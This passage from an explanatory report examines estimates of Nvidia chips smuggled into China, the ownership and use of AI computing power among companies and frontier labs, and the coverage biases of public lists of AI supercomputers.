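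The other large case, which rests on press reports rather than an indictment, concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia inspected its sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s (H100e). They are not necessarily in China, so Epoch AI models the share that went there as anywhere from none to all.

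Epoch AI then reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and divides it by the share of smuggling that it thinks has been uncovered. The result depends heavily on that share. In a simplified version of the calculation, three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the roughly 30,000 H100e from smaller cases add up to about 191,000 H100e. Subtracting 20% for inaccurate reports leaves about 153,000 to divide by the share uncovered.

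| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

The full simulation has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection alone could account for almost the whole range. Epoch AI's central value of 25% for the detection rate comes partly from the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). These are reasonable proxies, but nobody has measured the rate for AI chips, so prosecutors could have found most of the large schemes by now or only the careless ones.

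The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, an approach Epoch AI takes from CNAS. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024.

Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate. Epoch AI generally uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year, so 75 dealers would sell between about 15,000 and 900,000. Epoch AI allows for larger volumes between April and July 2025, when the United States had banned the H20. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion of smuggled chips in roughly that period. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips. It then scales up the total because some buyers probably bypass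 the dealers. The resulting median is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages random draws from the two calculations' distributions to get its final figure of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging makes extreme results rarer, so the lower end of this interval is higher than the lower end of either calculation. The narrower range would be justified if the two calculations had independent errors, but some cases appear in both, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips in the *Financial Times* investigation also appear in the Supermicro indictment. It would be safer to treat 290,000 as a plausible low figure than as a floor.

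### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI also compares its results with an estimate for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. Most of the apparent disagreement between the three estimates disappears when they cover the same year and use the same unit. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Year and unit | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
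| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

For 2024, Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is 24% higher than CNAS's by number and 54% higher by computing power. Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the chips were Hoppers, while CNAS assumed about 67% and a larger share of older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more Blackwells than ChinaTalk did. The *Financial Times* had described the B200, a Blackwell, as the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market, and the Supermicro indictment also mentions B200s.

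However, the three estimates share sources and assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. ChinaTalk started its 2025 projection from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's dealer calculation uses CNAS's assumptions about the number of dealers and their sales. All three also rely on much of the same journalism.

Trade data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smugglers have to hide shipments from Malaysian officials but have less reason to hide them from Chinese officials, because China does not prohibit the sale of chips that are under American export controls.

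Part of the gap may also be innocent, because customs agencies usually list an import under the country where the goods were made and an export under the last destination known when the goods leave. If a Malaysian factory sells ordinary servers to a Hong Kong trader who later resells them in China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. If the whole $3.2 billion was instead spent on Blackwell servers at $50,000 per chip, it would have bought 64,000 chips, or about 160,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. That share is plausible for one route, but the calculation does not measure how many chips arrived by other routes.

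The same comparison is harder for some other countries. GTAIC, a market-research company, notes in *GPU Market December 2024* (2024) that Taiwan and Vietnam rarely or never report to the United Nations trade database. Researchers who use that database have to fill in both countries' trade from their trading partners' records, which leaves no second set of figures to compare those records with.

Individual shipping records are more precise but cover very little. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for shipments that named a restricted Nvidia chip. It found 50 shipments, worth a total of about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). At $25,000 per chip, that is only about 540 chips. C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research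 institutions over about six months.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents mention by name. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the records of some high-value shipments had no weight, freight or insurance figures and listed suspiciously round import values. One Hong Kong company accounted for $8.7 million of the trade in a single day. So 540 chips is a useful minimum for this type of record, but it can't confirm a total in the hundreds of thousands.

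### Nvidia's objection

Epoch AI's list includes a case in which, according to a plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. Nvidia's claim that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", reported by Tom's Hardware, is therefore no longer tenable if taken literally.

A more recent example involves a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte checked the serial numbers and confirmed that it had delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had obtained the necessary export permits and had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations.

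A skeptic could reasonably question the size of the estimates instead. Of the two cases that dominate Epoch AI's list, one rests on unproven charges and the other on a discrepancy in one company's inventory. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse and only the $510 million of Supermicro servers had reached China, the simplified calculation above would start from about 59,000 H100e instead of 191,000. At a 25% detection rate, the total would be about 190,000, well below Epoch AI's 90% interval. Epoch AI responds that much smuggling goes undetected, which is very likely true but doesn't establish how much.

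Evidence from Chinese AI models can't settle the matter either. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis that found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could have smuggled the chips in or rented them abroad, and none of the smuggling estimates includes rented chips.

### Licensed exports

Legal sales to China have been easier to track because Nvidia designed special chips for that market. It sold the A800, H800 and H20 almost entirely to Chinese customers, so researchers can usually infer a chip's destination from its model. Exceptions include about $500 million of H20s that went to a customer elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American ban in April 2025. It puts all official Nvidia sales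 to China since 2022 at about 400,000 H100e, less than its central estimate for smuggling.

The United States lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. American officials have since licensed some exports of the more powerful H200. Nvidia sells the H200 in many countries, so researchers could not tell how many went to China even from an exact global sales figure.

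Nvidia had received H200 licenses by January 2026 but had not begun shipping. Jensen Huang later said Nvidia was starting up H200 production for customers in China, according to a photo caption in Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026). By September, according to Tom's Hardware, the United States was considering H200 sales case by case and imposing a 25% tariff, while China discouraged purchases but made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

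None of these accounts gives the number of H200s that arrived. Even a published list of licenses wouldn't show that, because a license only permits a sale. The buyer may order fewer chips than the license allows, or the Chinese government may block the import. The Commerce Department also treats license applications as confidential, so a count would probably have to come from Nvidia, its customers or Chinese customs data.

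### Chips that report where they are

CNAS proposes a more direct source of information. Chip designers would add software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. For example, a trusted computer at a known location could send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds can be at most 750 kilometers away, and China is well over 1,000 kilometers from there. Someone could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make the reply travel faster than light.

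Such a system would need to record which chip responded, when, and how far away it could have been. CNAS suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require owners outside the United States to prove their chips' location periodically as a condition of import. BIS could then see which chips had gone missing and trace them to the companies that exported them. In the Gigabyte case, by contrast, someone had to find the rack in Shanghai before anyone could look up its serial numbers.

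The checks would reveal less about chips that stop responding, which might be in China but might also be broken, switched off or in storage. Researchers outside government would learn nothing from the checks unless BIS published totals.

CNAS argued in 2025 that BIS could introduce the requirement under its existing licensing powers. BIS's November 2026 remote-access rule relies on companies' paperwork instead. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion.

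Malaysia plans to collect its own information. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Later that month he urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its records of customer checks, according to The Rakyat Post. His request suggests that the government did not have a complete list of the companies buying AI chips in Malaysia.

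## Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

Even a complete list of the companies that buy AI chips would leave out some of the heaviest users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI therefore estimates ownership and use separately in two datasets, Chip Owners and Chip Users, which rely on different evidence.

### One site, several companies

Ownership and use can be split among several companies, as at a large data center in Abilene, Texas. According to Epoch AI, the site belongs at least partly to Crusoe, a cloud company, and Blue Owl, an investment firm. Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing equipment, and OpenAI is the customer. People call the site Stargate Abilene, after a joint venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, but as far as Epoch AI knows, neither OpenAI nor the venture owns any of it.

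The legal owner of a chip holds title to it. Operational control belongs to whoever decides what the chip does and can take it away from a customer. The renter pays for access but isn't necessarily the user, because renters can rent capacity on to others. Microsoft, for example, rents some capacity from neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) and rents it on to its own customers. A chip could therefore belong to the neocloud CoreWeave, appear in Microsoft's accounts as a rental cost and run OpenAI's software.

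Joint ventures and special-purpose companies, which investors set up to hold a particular asset, complicate even legal ownership. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, the second of xAI's large sites near Memphis, and Meta plans a similar arrangement for its Hyperion data center. Epoch AI lists all of Colossus 2 under xAI for simplicity. A company may also own its chips outright but pledge them to a lender. Epoch AI advises against using its ownership figures to value a company's assets.

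### Dividing Nvidia's sales

The Chip Owners data divides estimated chip sales among buyers. This is straightforward for Google's and Amazon's own chips, since Epoch AI assigns all of them through 2025 to the company that designed them. It is much harder for Nvidia's chips because Nvidia publishes only the combined share of its largest customers, and the group it describes changes over time.

For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-center revenue to "large cloud service providers". For the quarter to January 2026, it attributed slightly more than half to "hyperscalers". Epoch AI takes the first group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the second to be those four plus Meta. Since the earlier figure excluded Meta, the combined share of the five companies had fallen, although the published percentage barely changed.

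Epoch AI splits the combined share using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data-center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's total revenue. Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft bought only data-center products, which puts its share of Nvidia's data-center revenue at just over 21%.

Capital spending can be used to check the analysts' figures, which attributed about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue to Meta. If that percentage had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch AI considered this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%.

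The last adjustment is for discounts. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for servers than neoclouds do. If hyperscalers buy half of all chips at a 10% discount, they pay 90% of the full price, and the average price across all buyers is 95%. A hyperscaler's dollar then buys about 1.06 times as many chips as the average dollar (0.95 ÷ 0.90).

There is little evidence of how many chips individual companies buy. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, but in January of that year Meta had said it planned to buy 340,000 Nvidia Hopper chips by the end of the year. Omdia may have counted only part of the year, and Meta never confirmed that it had carried out its plan.

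CoreWeave discloses much more, because it is a listed company that does little except rent out AI chips. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts (MW) of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. That is 1,472 watts of added capacity per added GPU, close to the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI calculates for an H100 from server specifications.

For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which reached 850 MW. Epoch AI converts this to about 497,000 working GPUs. At typical rental prices, that fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion in revenue that CoreWeave reported.

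### Shares at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its first estimate for the end of 2025 was about two-thirds. In April 2026 it found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which inflated the world total by about 5% (Epoch AI, 2026). Removing the duplicates raises the share from two-thirds to about 70%, so this error probably explains most of the revision.

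The table combines these results with figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The combined entry for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle and the entry for everyone else are what remains after subtracting the other owners.

| Owner | H100e | 90% interval | Share of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 4.3–5.9 million | 25% |
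| Meta | 2.3 million | 1.9–2.8 million | 12% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 7 million | – | 35% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 550,000 | – | 3% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1 million | – | 5% |
| Everyone else | 3 million | – | about 17% |

CoreWeave's figure includes chips awaiting installation, while xAI's mostly covers chips already running. The data also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own custom chips. Epoch AI thinks these two companies make far fewer custom chips than Google and Amazon do.

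Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the owners it groups under "Other". Neoclouds probably hold most of this computing power, and the rest belongs to businesses, research laboratories and companies such as Tesla, which reported having the equivalent of 120,000 H100 chips for training in September 2025. Some of it is in "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for projects that governments outside the United States promote. These projects accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, but companies, often neoclouds, own most of them.

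Most smuggled chips would appear in the "everyone else" row, so the ownership data is least detailed for the companies that matter most to export enforcement. Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from those it credits to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, and that most passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. Its central smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents would be about a fifth of the row.

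Assigning every TPU to Google won't work for 2026. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, which plans to deliver about 1 gigawatt (GW) of them during the year. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 600,000 chips, equal to about 1.4 million H100e. If they all arrive, Anthropic will own more computing power than CoreWeave did at the end of 2025.

### Estimating what OpenAI uses

Epoch AI's Chip Users data, released in September 2026, covers five developers of advanced AI models. It counts the capacity available to each for research, training and inference, including chips that are sometimes idle. The figures below are for the end of 2025.

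| Developer | Median H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
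| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about its sites |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, and estimated 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Converting power into computing capacity requires knowing which chips a company uses, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year matched what Nvidia had been selling about three months earlier.

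An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 1 MW supports about 690 H100s. A Blackwell in a GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts but is worth 2.53 H100e, so 1 MW of Blackwells provides about 1,210 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had roughly three Hoppers for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, which averages about 945 H100e per MW:

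1,900 MW × 945 H100e per MW ≈ 1.8 million H100e

The full model also includes some older A100s and allows for errors in the inputs, which gives a slightly lower median of 1.74 million. The estimate depends heavily on the chip mix, since the same 1.9 GW would equal 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a Blackwell.

Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's gigawatts refer to IT power, the power that computing equipment draws. If they instead include cooling and other building loads, the fleet is smaller. For example, if a building used 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, about 1.46 GW of the 1.9 GW would go to the chips and other IT equipment.

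Rounding matters more for earlier years than for 2025. OpenAI's apparent tripling during 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 GW, could have been anywhere from a 2.2-fold to a 4.3-fold increase, because the published 0.2 GW could represent 0.15 to 0.25 GW and the 0.6 GW could represent 0.55 to 0.65 GW.

Press reports of OpenAI's spending provide an independent check on the compute estimate based on its power figures. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI uses that year's rental prices to convert this to 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, 6% below the estimate from power. The estimates for 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

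Anthropic's figure rests on weaker evidence. It comes from a memo to investors in which OpenAI, which had an interest in how they saw its competitor, estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, or 74% of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or it may have paid less for it, since it relies heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips.

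### Google DeepMind and the problem of ranking

Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but it doesn't publish how many it gives to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of the 5.0 million H100e Google owned at the end of 2025 were running. It then has to work out DeepMind's share of those.

Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, provided one clue when she said that about half of the company's computing capacity would go to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI isn't sure whether she was measuring power, money or computing performance. Nor does the cloud half go entirely to outsiders, because it includes business customers' use of Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models. Epoch AI's central guesses are that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

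DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applying 46% to 3.4 million H100e gives about 1.6 million. Both guesses could be far off, and Epoch AI uses ranges of 20% to 60% for the cloud half and 40% to 80% for the rest. SemiAnalysis thought that about 40% of Google's total capacity went to training DeepMind's models. That is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement, because it would leave only 10% for search, advertising, consumer use of Gemini and everything else outside the cloud business.

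OpenAI's median estimate is about 10% higher than DeepMind's, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes only that OpenAI "may have had a narrow lead". DeepMind would have matched OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e if it used 51% of Google's running chips. Epoch AI's interval for that share is 32% to 67%, so either company could easily have been ahead. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly lognormal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), the published intervals imply about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more.

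Companies can sometimes be ranked even when their intervals overlap. OpenAI's and Anthropic's intervals also overlap, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more capacity, partly because it had raised much more money. A shared source of error can also move two estimates in the same direction without changing their order. The OpenAI and DeepMind estimates share little error, since OpenAI's depends mainly on its electrical power and DeepMind's on how Google divides its chips.

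The two figures also cover slightly different sets of chips. DeepMind's includes the chips that serve Gemini to Google's cloud customers, while OpenAI's probably excludes the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's customers. Epoch AI thinks including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e.

Meta presents a problem similar to Google's because it uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI assumes that between 33% and 80% of Meta's running chips went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, and admits this range is "vibe-sy".

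### The developers' share of the world total

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the roughly 16 million H100e that were running, assuming chips take three months to install.

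With a six-month installation delay, only about 12 million H100e would have been running. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta would also fall, because they depend on the delay, but OpenAI's would hardly change. The five developers' share would be about 47%. The claim that they used less than half is therefore plausible, but it depends on an installation time that nobody has measured across the industry.

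These shares can't be added to the ownership shares because most of the chips appear in both datasets. A rule that applied only to owners would cover the companies that own most of the chips OpenAI uses, but not OpenAI itself.

### A rental in the landlord's accounts

In May 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The prospectus included the terms of SpaceX's recent agreement to rent computing capacity to Anthropic. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage on a software blog. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026 while SpaceX added capacity. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

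The passage describes the rental as access to capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II" but does not give the number of chips. Elsewhere in the prospectus, as Epoch AI notes, SpaceX put the two sites' combined power at about 1.0 GW. That figure includes capacity SpaceX keeps for its own models, so readers can't use it to work out how much Anthropic rents.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic is renting all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e. It is also renting part of Colossus 2. The size of that part isn't public, but the monthly payment gives some idea of the total if one assumes a price:

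| Assumed price per H100e per hour | Capacity that $1.25 billion a month would rent |
|---|---|
| $2.00 | 860,000 H100e |
| $4.50 | 380,000 H100e |
| $6.10 | 280,000 H100e (Colossus 1 alone) |

Google's deal with SpaceX suggests the middle price. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwells worth about 280,000 H100e. At $2, Anthropic would have been renting more than the whole gigawatt, which Epoch AI's figures imply was roughly 830,000 H100e. The sites have since grown to about 1.4 million H100e. The higher prices seem more likely, but contracts can differ in ways that the monthly payment doesn't show.

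The contract also leaves SpaceX with considerable control over the chips Anthropic uses. Either company can end it with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX wrote in the prospectus that it could reassign the capacity to "our own internal initiatives if needed". A forecast that counts these chips as Anthropic's until 2029 assumes that neither company ends the contract early and that SpaceX does not reassign the capacity.

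Other cloud providers disclose less about their customers. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave said that its two largest customers accounted for 45% and 20% of revenue, but didn't name them. Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. No other customer accounted for more than 10% of the quarter's $2 billion in revenue. From this, Epoch AI could infer that Meta, which had signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, was then spending at most about $800 million a year there.

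## What do public lists of clusters cover?

Estimates based on chip sales divide the world's chips among companies but don't identify individual clusters. Public announcements sometimes do, because companies and governments often publicize the large clusters they build. Cloud providers also have to tell customers which chips they can rent and where. Researchers have used both sources to make lists and maps, but these leave out most of the world's AI chips, and some owners are far more likely to appear in them than others.

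### Building a list from announcements

Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of just over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. It includes systems that have AI chips on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful system at the time they opened. By March 2025, that threshold was about 2,000 H100 equivalents.

The researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering the period in 12-day steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted the names and chip counts. More than 20,000 websites yielded about 2,500 possible systems, which the team checked by hand. The team also used existing lists and searches by two Chinese-speaking analysts. For each system, they looked for the number and type of chips, the opening date, performance, owner, location, power and cost. Much of this information was missing. Owners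 had reported power for only 15% of systems, so the team estimated the rest from the chips.

The dataset has 825 entries, including older systems and some that didn't qualify, and the analysis uses 470 of them. The researchers dropped 113 systems that were still planned, 92 possible duplicates and 150 others. Including the planned systems would have added about 920,000 H100s to the 830,000 H100s and H200s already running.

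Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. About half of that growth came from more chips and half from faster ones. Power needs doubled every year, and hardware costs nearly doubled. Companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of total performance and China about 15%.

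These totals include only a small part of what existed. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covered 10% to 20% of the performance of all AI supercomputers in early 2025. They based this partly on public reports of how many Nvidia chips each company had by the end of 2024:

| Owner | Publicly reported chips | Chips in the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
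| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

The reported totals are uncertain, and some include only purchases made in 2024. The paper puts coverage of Amazon's cloud business at 0% in one place and 10% in another. Amazon had announced clusters of 20,000 H100s but had not made clear whether each was on one campus, so the researchers left them out.

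Coverage also depends on who makes the chip. The dataset includes 20% to 37% of all H100s and H200s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Nvidia sells to many customers and benefits from publicizing their projects. Google mostly kept its TPUs for its own data centers in those years and had less reason to advertise them.

### How equal fleets can look unequal

Suppose countries A and B each have 100 identical clusters. Companies in A announce 50% of theirs, and companies in B announce 10%. A perfect search of public announcements would find 50 clusters in A and 10 in B, so A would seem to have five times as much computing power as B. This is selection bias, since a cluster's chance of appearing on the list depends on its owner. Searching harder wouldn't help, because the missing clusters were never announced.

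A researcher who knew the two announcement rates could correct the error by dividing 50 by 0.5 and 10 by 0.1. But working out those rates requires an independent estimate of each country's total, and the list was supposed to provide that total.

Growth rates are less vulnerable. If both fleets double and the announcement rates stay the same, the list will show 100 clusters in A and 20 in B. The comparison between the countries will still be wrong, but each country's growth rate will be right. If B's companies also start announcing 20% of their clusters, B's listed total will rise from 10 to 40, and its fleet will appear to have quadrupled when it only doubled.

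Something like this seems to have happened with China. Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese total with an estimate by the market-research firm IDC:

| End of year | In the dataset (16-bit FLOP/s) | IDC's estimate for China | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 2.6 × 10^20 | 13% |
| 2023 | 4.2 × 10^19 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 10% |
| 2024 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 7.3 × 10^20 | 20% |

China's listed computing power grew about 3.5-fold in 2024, while IDC's estimate grew only 1.7-fold. If IDC is right, the extra growth came from the list becoming more complete.

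### Which findings hold up

The estimated growth rate of the largest systems, 2.5-fold a year, holds up well despite gaps in the dataset. It is based on 57 systems that were among the world's ten most powerful when they opened, so missing small clusters don't affect it. Some large clusters are probably missing too, since the dataset has a plausible match for only about half of the 25 largest known training runs. But even if the leading systems of 2025 were really twice as powerful as those listed, and the 2019 figures were correct, the growth rate over those six years would rise only to about 2.8-fold a year.

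The estimated growth rate depends more on the starting point. In March 2025 Colossus had over 50 times the performance of Summit, an American government machine that led in 2019, which works out to growth of only about 1.9-fold a year. Summit and several other early systems were well above the later trend, and Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether those systems were the largest of their time or the dataset is missing others.

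The shift towards companies is also convincing, but its measured size is unreliable because governments are usually more open about their systems. If companies' computing power were only a third as likely to be listed as governments', correcting for this would raise the companies' share from 40% to 67% in 2019 and from 80% to 92% in 2025. Their share would then have grown by 25 percentage points instead of 40.

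The dataset's national shares are much less reliable. It shows about 4.8 times as much computing power in the United States as in China, measured by 16-bit performance. If coverage of each country could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, the true ratio could be between 2.4 and 9.6. Pilz and colleagues think their country shares are roughly representative because coverage seems similar in both countries. However, they could check coverage against an independent national total only for China, because they found no reliable total for any other country.

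A single site can also greatly change a country's total. Colossus's 200,000 chips account for nearly a quarter of the 850,000 H100e listed in the United States. China's listed total is 110,000 H100e, so adding one unannounced cluster as large as Colossus would nearly triple it.

Epoch AI estimated the yearly American share from customs and production figures rather than announcements, and found it was no higher than 63% in any year from 2022 to 2024. That suggests the list's 75% share was too high, although the comparison isn't exact because the list includes older systems and leaves out small clusters.

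These qualifications are easy to overlook. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, writes that the United States "controls 75% of global AI compute" and that China accounts for 15%. These numbers match the dataset's shares, but the shares are based on where the listed clusters are located, not who controls them.

### Newer lists

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the page that hosts the dataset, labels it "deprecated" and links to a newer database of large data centers that also uses satellite images.

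Outsiders can't fully check the Chinese entries in the old dataset either. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that the public version leaves out the clusters' names and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, so a cluster of 15,000 chips would appear as 20,000. This is meant to protect the sources. According to Pilz and colleagues, some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports were later censored or replaced with malware.

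*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States. Pilz and colleagues took a few of their entries from it, so the two lists aren't fully independent. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026), from an investment firm, counts Nvidia GPUs by operator up to July 2026. It separates chips that are deployed, being installed or only announced, which helps readers distinguish working clusters from planned ones.

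### The Top500 and its missing machines

The Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that began in 1993, is much older than any of these lists. Owners take part voluntarily by running LINPACK, a test of how quickly a machine solves linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. AI mostly uses 16-bit or lower precision, so the ranking can misrepresent AI performance. For example, Pilz and colleagues find that Microsoft's Eagle is only about 27% faster on LINPACK than Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, but nearly seven times faster in 8-bit arithmetic.

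The Top500 has also become less complete. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, the United States often imposed sanctions after Chinese supercomputer announcements. It added companies such as Sugon and several national computing centers to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022. A 2023 OECD analysis still found more of the listed machines in China (32%) than in the United States (25%) or the European Union (21%), because older entries stay on the list until faster machines displace them. Without new submissions, China's share will fall even if the country keeps building supercomputers.

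Private companies have different reasons to stay off these lists. Running LINPACK takes machine time they could use to train models or serve customers, and publishing a detailed result lets competitors see what hardware they have. Pilz and colleagues note that companies sometimes publish promotional blog posts instead, which are often vague about the number and size of their largest systems.

### Mapping cloud regions

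Cloud catalogs avoid part of this problem, because a provider can't easily rent out chips without telling customers that it has them. Customers choose a cloud region and see which chips it offers. A region is a group of connected data centers in one area, usually named after a nearby city.

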